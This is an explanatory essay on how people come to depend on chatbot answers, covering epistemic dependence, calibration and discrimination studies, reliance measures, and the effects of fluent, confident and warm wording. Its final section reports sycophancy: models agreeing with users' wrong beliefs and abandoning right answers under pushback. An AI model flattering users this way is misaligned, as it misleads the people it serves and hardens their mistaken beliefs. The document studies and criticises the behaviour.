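# Epistemic dependence on chatbots: fluent answers, the feeling of being informed, and the lag in verification

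## Depending on others for knowledge, and what a chatbot changes

Epistemic dependence is believing something on the word of a source without having examined the source's grounds, and often without being able to. Patients depend on doctors in this way, drivers on mechanics, and nearly everyone on the writers of encyclopedias. Philosophers have mostly treated it as a relation between people, where one knows something and another takes their word for it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have taken a growing share of their questions to chatbots. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject within seconds, in conversational prose that reads smoothly whether or not the answer is correct. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists now study how people decide which of these answers to believe, how often they believe wrong ones, and how often they come away feeling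 that they understand more than they do.

### Why taking someone's word is often rational

Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

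Suppose person A has evidence for a claim p and person B has none. Hardwig's account rests on the principle that B still has good reasons to believe p if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons concern whether A carried out the inquiry needed to judge p, and they add nothing to the case for p itself. B may also rely on C's opinion of A, but any such chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

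B may lack the training to carry out the inquiry, or the talent to acquire that training, and may be unable to follow A's reasons even when A explains them. Hardwig still considered it rational for B to believe on A's authority. His main reason was that people in any complex culture collectively know far more than one person could check, so if belief on authority were irrational, individuals would become less rational as their culture came to know more.

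Hardwig accepted that a capable layperson can read up on a few chosen subjects until they can judge the expert. One might object, following Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, that they ought to do this whenever they rely on an expert, but someone who tried would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything. Asking other doctors about one's own doctor is sensible, but it lengthens the chain of dependence without ending it. Experts depend on others too. Hardwig cited a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of its authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

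Deference has limits on this account. A layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks. They may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, or who seems to be lying or covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, the layperson must suspend judgment or choose on a nonrational basis. Even a careful person will sometimes pick the wrong authority.

Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepted that experts depend on one another but rejected Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence for p, which he held responsible for the paradoxical parts of Hardwig's position. Hardwig had foreseen a dispute over the word "evidence" and replied that B's reasons depend on A's, whatever one calls them. That weaker point is enough to show the difficulty with chatbots. B needs grounds for thinking that A has done the work, and when the answer comes from a program,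 it is not obvious who or what stands in A's place. Whether a belief formed this way can count as knowledge is a further dispute.

### How people judge a source

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. This vigilance is compatible with trust. They compared it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going.

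Part of this vigilance concerns the source. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning they have real information, and benevolent, meaning they are willing to share it. Both vary with the occasion. Sperber and colleagues imagined a friend, Joan, whom one can trust about Japanese prints, though less so when she is selling one. Children as young as three prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem well-meaning. Adults also rely on quick impressions. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, trustworthiness ratings of faces seen for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

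Listeners also check the content of what they are told. Understanding a sentence brings some related beliefs to mind, and a clash with those beliefs is a warning. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, and the listener thought Gil was a doctor, the listener can't accept both, since medical training takes too long. This check takes little extra effort because understanding the sentence has already brought the relevant beliefs to mind. But people often ask about a subject because they know little about it, so they hold few beliefs that a false answer could contradict.

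Psychologists disagree about how alert people are to false information by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people accept a statement first and doubt it later. Sperber and colleagues objected that it made no difference to the participants whether such a sentence was false. When Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. So people may well check more when the answer matters more, although Sperber and colleagues called several of their own assumptions speculative.

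### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numerical weights. During training, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the weights according to the gap between the prediction and the actual token. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe how the model learns the statistical patterns of the language by repeating this over an enormous body of text from the web. To answer a question, the model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. They were writing about the systems of 2023. Developers have since made answers more accurate by adding further training on solutions that pass a check, long stretches of intermediate reasoning, and routine web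 search. The model still produces its reply token by token, using the same process for true and false sentences.

The tone of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. In March 2023, one of the paper's authors asked Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Google's highlighted answer was 1503 and ChatGPT's was 1802. Nothing in the form of ChatGPT's answer marks it as wrong, so a reader would catch the error only by knowing roughly when Leonardo lived. Current models answer questions like that one correctly. Their mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where fewer readers know enough to notice them.

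A chatbot also uses the word "I", takes follow-up questions and seems to grasp badly worded requests. Heersmink and colleagues argue that this conversational format can lead some users to trust it more than they should. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which participants found a more conversational chatbot more credible even when its answers were wrong.

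### One question put to three sources

A man who takes a common blood-pressure drug might hurt his back and want to know whether he can safely take ibuprofen. The answer depends partly on how well his kidneys work.

A patient who asks his doctor about a medicine has a good deal of evidence about whether to trust the answer. The doctor's licence means that more senior experts once tested the doctor and that an institution penalises false claims to the title. The patient may remember whether earlier advice turned out well or badly. He can also see whether the doctor looks at his file, asks about his kidneys, or hesitates and goes to check. None of this lets him assess the pharmacology, but it helps him judge whether the doctor has done the work, as Hardwig's formula requires.

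A search engine gives him a ranked list of pages. Sperber and colleagues discussed Google as a tool for assessing sources as well as finding them. Google ranks a page partly by how many other sites link to it, giving more weight to links from important sites. Users who don't know this can still see that the top results are usually good, and they treat the ranking as a tentative suggestion about where to look first. The man can also see that one page comes from a national health service and another from a forum, and he notices if they disagree. Those cues are getting weaker because search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the list. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported that 60% of US adults read such summaries.

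A chatbot gives the user one answer, fitted to his question. If it links to its sources, he can open them and judge them by the same cues he would use with search engine results. If he doesn't, he can judge the answer only by the company's reputation, his past experience with the chatbot, and the prose itself. That experience may come mostly from recipes and emails, and it includes only the errors he happened to discover. A clear and technically correct-sounding paragraph about kidneys is decent evidence of competence when a person writes it, since few people could do so without having studied the subject, but a language model can write such a paragraph about anything.

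Doctors offer most of the cues people say they want from a health source. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (April 2026) reports that 75% of US adults consider it highly important that their sources have medical training, 73% that they are open about conflicts of interest, and 72% that they are easy to understand. A chatbot clearly meets only the last of these criteria. Among people who get health information from chatbots, 41% rated the information highly for being easy to understand, about the same share as for major health websites.

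### Trust, reliance and understanding

Researchers distinguish several ideas that people run together in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, in this case the man's expectation that the chatbot is right about ibuprofen. Reliance is what he does with the answer, above all whether he adopts it. He may rely on an answer he doesn't much trust because the pharmacy is shut and his back hurts, or trust an answer and never act on it. Overreliance means adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Both terms depend on whether the answer is right, so a person who carelessly follows chatbots all day without meeting an error has not overrelied in this sense.

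An illusion of understanding is a separate failure that can occur even when the answer is correct. The chatbot may explain accurately how ibuprofen and the blood-pressure drug interact in the kidney, and the man may feel that he now understands it. If he cannot then explain the interaction to his wife, or work out whether the same warning covers aspirin, he understands it less well than he thinks.

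### How many people ask, and how often the answer is right

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though the wording of the question had changed. 24% of adults use them daily. The most common purpose was searching for information, which 42% of all adults had done, while 20% had sought medical advice and 13% news. 28% of adults said chatbots help them be informed, and 5% said chatbots hurt. Since about half of adults use chatbots, that means more than half of users feel better informed. The figure measures only how informed people feel, and users who had absorbed errors without noticing would give the same answer.

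Health is the best-documented case. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults in a June survey used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The 34% figure is higher than February's 20%, but more people say yes to a list of eight purposes than to a single item on medical advice, so the difference is weak evidence of growth. Health professionals remain a far more common source than chatbots. In a late-February poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, reported by PBS, about 8 in 10 adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about 3 in 10 from AI tools.

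Many people evidently find health information from chatbots useful without being sure that it is right. Of the chatbot health users in the June survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. But when Pew Research Center asked about accuracy in October 2025, only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, compared with 65% of those who got it from health care providers. Frequent chatbot users were much more confident, with 45% rating the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of occasional users. The survey does not show whether good experiences made frequent users more confident or whether people who trusted chatbots from the start use them more.

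The habit is more widespread among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 82% had used AI to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Daily use was lowest in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, at 20%, and reached almost 40% in Brazil, so American surveys may understate how common the practice is elsewhere.

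People who ask a chatbot a question usually get a correct answer. Current models are reliable on ordinary factual questions, and they do better than human experts on some difficult tasks. But the wrong answers are hard to spot, and general suspicion is a poor way to find them. Suppose that 95 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right. A reader who accepts them all ends up with five false beliefs. A warier reader who rejects three of the five wrong answers, but also a tenth of the right ones, gives up nine or ten true answers to avoid three false ones. That may still be worthwhile when a mistake could damage someone's health, but for most questions it isn't, unless the reader has some way of telling which answers to doubt.

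## Measuring whether people trust the right answers

Researchers test how well people know which answers to doubt by showing them a chatbot's answers, asking how likely each one is to be right, and comparing those probabilities with whether each answer is actually right. This measures two abilities, calibration and discrimination, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

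Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Someone who gives 80% to each of fifty answers is well calibrated if forty of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

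ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so too little confidence counts as an error just as too much does. A perfectly calibrated person scores 0.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Someone rating answers at random scores about 0.5, and someone who always rates right answers above wrong ones scores 1.

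Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. A user is 90% confident in eight of the answers, of which five are right, and 60% confident in the other two, of which one is right. In the 90% bin, 62.5% of the answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 27.5 percentage points. In the 60% bin, half are right, so the gap is 10 points.

ECE = 0.8 × 0.275 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.24

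AUC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The user gave the right answer higher confidence in 5 pairs, lower confidence in 3, and equal confidence in 16. Ties count as half, so AUC is (5 + 8) ÷ 24, or about 0.54. This user is 24 points too confident on average and barely better than chance at telling which answers are wrong.

A second user who gives 60% to all ten answers has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. Her average confidence matches the answers' accuracy, but it doesn't help her find the four errors. A third user gives 90% to the six right answers and 70% to the four wrong ones. Her ECE is 0.34, worse than the first user's, but her AUC is 1, and she could avoid every error by ignoring the answers she rated 70%. Discrimination matters more for deciding which answers to check, while calibration matters for deciding whether an answer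 is safe enough to act on at all.

Other common scores can be high even when a method can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares ways of automatically accepting or rejecting a model's answers, 81% of which were right. A rule that accepts every answer gets an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers accepted.) A language model acting as a judge gets 0.90, so judged by F1 it seems barely worth running. But its AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the rule that accepts everything.

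### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both abilities in language models and in people reading their answers. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States and gave each 40 questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered short trivia questions. Participants read each question with the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

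The researchers also measured each model's confidence in its answers but did not show it to participants. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the letter C, relative to A, B and D, can serve as its confidence in answer C. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

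| | Model confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Given one right and one wrong answer with ordinary explanations, readers would rate the right one higher about six times in ten. The models' own probabilities would rank it higher about three times in four. Those probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers through the explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at this. With GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, a difference too small to count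 as evidence.

The calibration figures need more caution because the researchers chose questions to spread model confidence evenly, which meant including an unusual number of hard ones. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a 5,000-question trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked 22 points overconfident without misreading anything. This problem affects AUC less, because raising or lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change it.

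In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of certainty. The shortest were bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and the longest typically ran from 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Each increase in length made participants more confident, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.57 with the bare statements and 0.54 with the longest explanations.

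With all three models, "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence and "I am sure" raised it. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. The results, in the last column of the table, are better than those for ordinary explanations in every row.

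This was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot that adjusted its wording throughout. The researchers also tuned the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence on the same data they used to measure the improvement, which inflates the result. But the tuning does not explain all of the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

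Matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to pick an answer, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Someone who correctly doubts answer C still has to choose between A, B and D, and few of these participants knew enough to do that. Outside the experiment they could have looked the question up, so knowing which answers to doubt is probably more useful there than it was in the experiment.

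Steyvers and colleagues offered two guesses about why a model with informative internal probabilities writes explanations that all sound equally confident. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. The other is that, once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### Measurements of newer models

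The models in that study date from 2022 to 2024. Researchers have since measured many newer ones, usually by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

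To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the team told each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess their age at death and give the probability that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. For guesses within a year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within twenty years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, were much better calibrated than the others, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150.

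ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from 2025 and 2026 on 200 private multiple-choice questions. ECE changes with the number of bins a researcher chooses, so they relied mainly on the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing at random among four options, and honestly stating 25% each time, gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last at 0.367. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The best models can therefore state their confidence about as well as a careful person, at least on this small test, but a newer model is not always better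 at it.

Models, like people, can be well calibrated but still discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of reading a model's confidence, with almost identical ECEs of between 0.036 and 0.043. Yet one of them, based on agreement among repeated answers, does more than twice as well as stated confidence on the Brier score component that reflects discrimination. Correcting calibration afterwards doesn't improve discrimination either. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), rescaling GPT-4.1's overconfident probabilities cut ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, while AUC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference within the margin of error.

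*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and reports that models' AUC on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, a range that includes the figures Steyvers and colleagues obtained from older models. In the paper's example, a model gets a quarter of its answers wrong and its confidence has an AUC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also discard 52% of its correct ones. A chatbot that withholds answers when its confidence is low therefore faces much the same trade-off as the wary reader who rejects good answers along with bad.

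A model's stated confidence may also partly reflect factors other than the chance that an answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, on a set of short factual questions, the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted whether the model would decline to answer (AUC about 0.75) much better than whether its answer was correct (about 0.55). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that confidence also depended on who gave the answer, with some wrong answers receiving almost no confidence when the user proposed them and up to 60% when the model had given them itself.

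Far fewer new studies measure readers, and apparently none directly repeats the reader AUC measurement with current models. Recent user studies have measured related things. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people saw an AI's numerical probabilities, which chatbots don't normally display. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants tried to predict how a chatbot would behave, rather than whether its answers were accurate, and their predictions got worse after they had talked to it for ten minutes.

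Readers' calibration has probably improved because models now make fewer mistakes. If a chatbot gets nine answers in ten right, a reader who is 90% confident in every answer has an ECE of 0. But their AUC is still 0.5, which means they can't tell which answer is wrong. Better models can therefore eliminate overconfidence without helping readers find the remaining errors.

### Whether people change their minds at the right times

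Confidence ratings don't show what people do with an answer, and agreement with the model is hard to interpret. Participants in the Steyvers experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time, but some might have chosen it without the model's help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer and the AI's advice agree.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer each question twice, before and after seeing the advice. They proposed two rates, both of which use only cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

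Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, and someone who never does scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. Schemmer and colleagues define overreliance as abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. The term usually means adopting a wrong answer, so their definition is narrower and excludes people who had no answer of their own.

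In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text-classifying program that predates chatbots. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. One group saw only the program's verdict, and the other also saw which words had influenced it. Highlighting the words may have helped people accept good advice, since the rate of switching to correct advice rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. It didn't help them reject bad advice. People kept right answers against wrong advice 71.9% of the time without the highlighting and 69.5% of the time with it.

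The two rates have to be weighted by how often each situation comes up. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 questions right, and a person working alone would get 60% right, both among the questions the chatbot gets right and among those it gets wrong. The person would then be right on 3 of the 5 questions the chatbot gets wrong, and wrong on 38 of the 95 it gets right. At rates close to those in the first group of the hotel experiment, they would keep about 2 of those 3 right answers and reject correct advice on about 27 of the 38 questions. They would do much better by accepting all the advice. People would presumably switch more often if they knew the chatbot was that accurate, but a high rate of self-reliance isn't good in itself when the advice is nearly always right.

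*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes how often people follow advice from how well they can tell when to follow it. A person can follow a chatbot as often as its accuracy warrants, but on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust chatbots less, or more, can correct only how often they follow the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues noted that answering first may anchor people to their initial judgment, which could explain why so few switched. It also differs from much everyday use of chatbots, where people ask because they have no answer yet. Still, 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had participants decide before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 also used laypeople or paid online workers, often on tasks where little was at stake for them.

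### Why trust questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Asking people whether they trust a chatbot is much easier than observing what they do with its answers, but Raees and Papangelis concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People answer a questionnaire with a general impression of the chatbot, but they rely on its answers one at a time, and each answer is right or wrong regardless of the system's average accuracy.

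In the hotel experiment, the group that saw highlighted words switched to correct advice more often than the other group, but the two groups' average trust was almost the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Across individuals, the more trusting participants switched to correct advice more often, but they also gave up right answers for wrong advice more often. The questionnaire measured how willing people were to follow the program, not how well they knew when to follow it.

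People also rely on sources they don't trust much. Someone with a sore back, for example, might follow a chatbot's advice despite doubting it because the pharmacy is shut. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. The Pew surveys fit this pattern, with far more users calling chatbots' health information helpful than rating it highly accurate.

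Terminology makes it harder to distinguish reported reliance from observed reliance. De Duro and Veltri (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, developed a trust questionnaire and named one of its two components "reliance on LLMs". That component is based on what people report about themselves, not on observations of whether they adopt an LLM's answers.

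*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs record what users type next but not most of their beliefs and later decisions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got around part of this problem by planting plausible errors in a chatbot's answers. They asked 77 people to use the chatbot to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip, then checked how many of the errors ended up in the finished work. They also recorded every click, scroll and paste. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task instructions and copy whole sections of text. Some of them hesitated over a false answer and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted it.

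## Why fluent answers are believed

Participants in the Steyvers experiments had little to judge an answer by except the explanation that came with it. Readers in that position find text more persuasive when it is easy to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency and had studied its effect on belief for decades before chatbots existed.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a classic 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants heard 40 statements, some true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and some false, and rated how likely each was to be true. In a second session they rated 40 statements, half of them repeated from the first. They rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true than the new ones, a result known as the illusory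 truth effect.

People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, even when they don't recognise it. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend only on people remembering the statement and deliberately counting that in its favour. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign that it is true.

If that is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should have a similar effect. Reber and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in easy-to-read colours (blue or red) and others in harder-to-read ones (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read, though the effect was small, about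 0.13 standard deviations. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found something similar with rhyme. People thought "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than the same saying ending in "flock conjointly".

Ease of reading sometimes reflects the quality of a text. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But readers notice the ease more readily than its source. Sentences are also easier to process when they end the way the reader expects. A language model builds its sentences from likely next tokens, so its prose is probably easy to process in this way whether or not the content is sound.

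### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones. It was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41), and some studies found no reliable effect for extremely implausible claims.

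The later effect was 0.47 if people only read or heard a statement when they first encountered it, but fell to 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero, if they had to judge whether it was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

Signs that a particular statement was false worked much better. With such cues, the effect reversed to −0.18, so people judged repeated statements less true than new ones. Phrases such as "it is unlikely that" produced an effect of −0.57, although that figure rests on only seven results. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles the general warnings, so it probably does little. Expressing doubt about a particular claim is more likely to work.

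All the studies in this meta-analysis varied repetition, and most used single sentences. They support the idea that ease affects belief, but they don't show how much a well-written paragraph increases belief. Reber and Unkelbach cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which fluency influenced judgments most when a statement was surprisingly easy to process. Someone who uses a chatbot every day expects smooth prose, so it may sway them less than it sways a newcomer.

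Some users say they trust a chatbot's answers because of how they sound. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

### Confident wording

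Readers respond to how confident an answer sounds as well as how easy it is to read. The Steyvers experiments showed the effect of confidence with phrases such as "I am sure" and "I am not sure". Taking such phrases at face value is sensible when the speaker uses them selectively. A doctor who says "I'd want to check that" about one drug but not another tells the patient which answer is less certain.

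A chatbot gives no such help if it always sounds certain or always hedges. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* proposes that a model should say it is uncertain when it would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. The paper accepts that this standard would not catch errors the model repeats consistently, which it calls "honest mistakes."

### Conversational tone

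Liao and Sundar's experiment in *Chat but Verify*, which McVerry reported, tested the effect of tone directly. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a prompt from a prepared list and sent it, and the assistant replied with false information. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants then rated the chatbot's credibility.

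Liao and Sundar preregistered the design and randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and it came with one of four arrangements for verification:

- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button for checking the answer that users had to click before continuing
- the same kind of button, but optional

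Participants found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when its claims were blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar explain that conversation makes people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. In an earlier conference abstract on the experiment, they had instead emphasised social presence, the feeling of being with someone. Both could contribute, but the evidence that tone matters is stronger than the evidence about why.

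The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, which nearly half of those given the choice did. People who chose to check may already have been more doubtful, so the result from the optional button doesn't prove that checking made them sceptical. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click.

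Every answer in the experiment was false, so any fall in trust counted as an improvement, even if a tool had only made people suspicious of everything. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more inclined to believe whatever they read.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that answered about half of them correctly. Some participants had a neutral version and others a warm one. The warm version gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web or ask another chatbot.

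When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (a logistic regression coefficient of 0.72, p = 0.030). The coefficient was almost the same when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues present this as an effect on overreliance, since the result for right answers missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The similar coefficients more naturally suggest that warmth made people somewhat readier to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

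The warm chatbot did not measurably reduce accuracy on the questions it got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's answer probably picked another wrong one. Earlier findings on warmth are mixed too. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, though its guidance was worse.

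### Links to sources

Readers may be reassured by a link under an answer without opening it, because it suggests that the answer can be checked. Yazan and colleagues instructed their chatbots always to link to sources and regenerated the prepared answers until every link worked, so the wrong answers had working links too.

Only 1% of the web pages participants opened came from the chatbot's own links, excluding other chatbots and AI summaries. Participants could still check answers without those links, because the page also had a button that opened a Google search for the question, and many people preferred to look for themselves. Since every answer had links, the experiment can't show whether links made people more likely to believe an answer.

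### Agreement with the user

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users' stated or implied beliefs. Researchers call this sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues across seven families of models. When a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is X" and X was wrong, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. In tests by Fanous and colleagues, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Both sets of tests date from 2025, so current rates may differ.

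A chatbot's agreement can make people more certain. Batista and Griffiths report that in a study by Rathje and colleagues (2025), people held more extreme attitudes, and were more certain of them, after talking briefly with a sycophantic chatbot. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who consulted a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict with another person became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. People in both studies preferred the flattering chatbot. Rathje's participants rated its responses higher in quality, and Cheng's considered it less biased.

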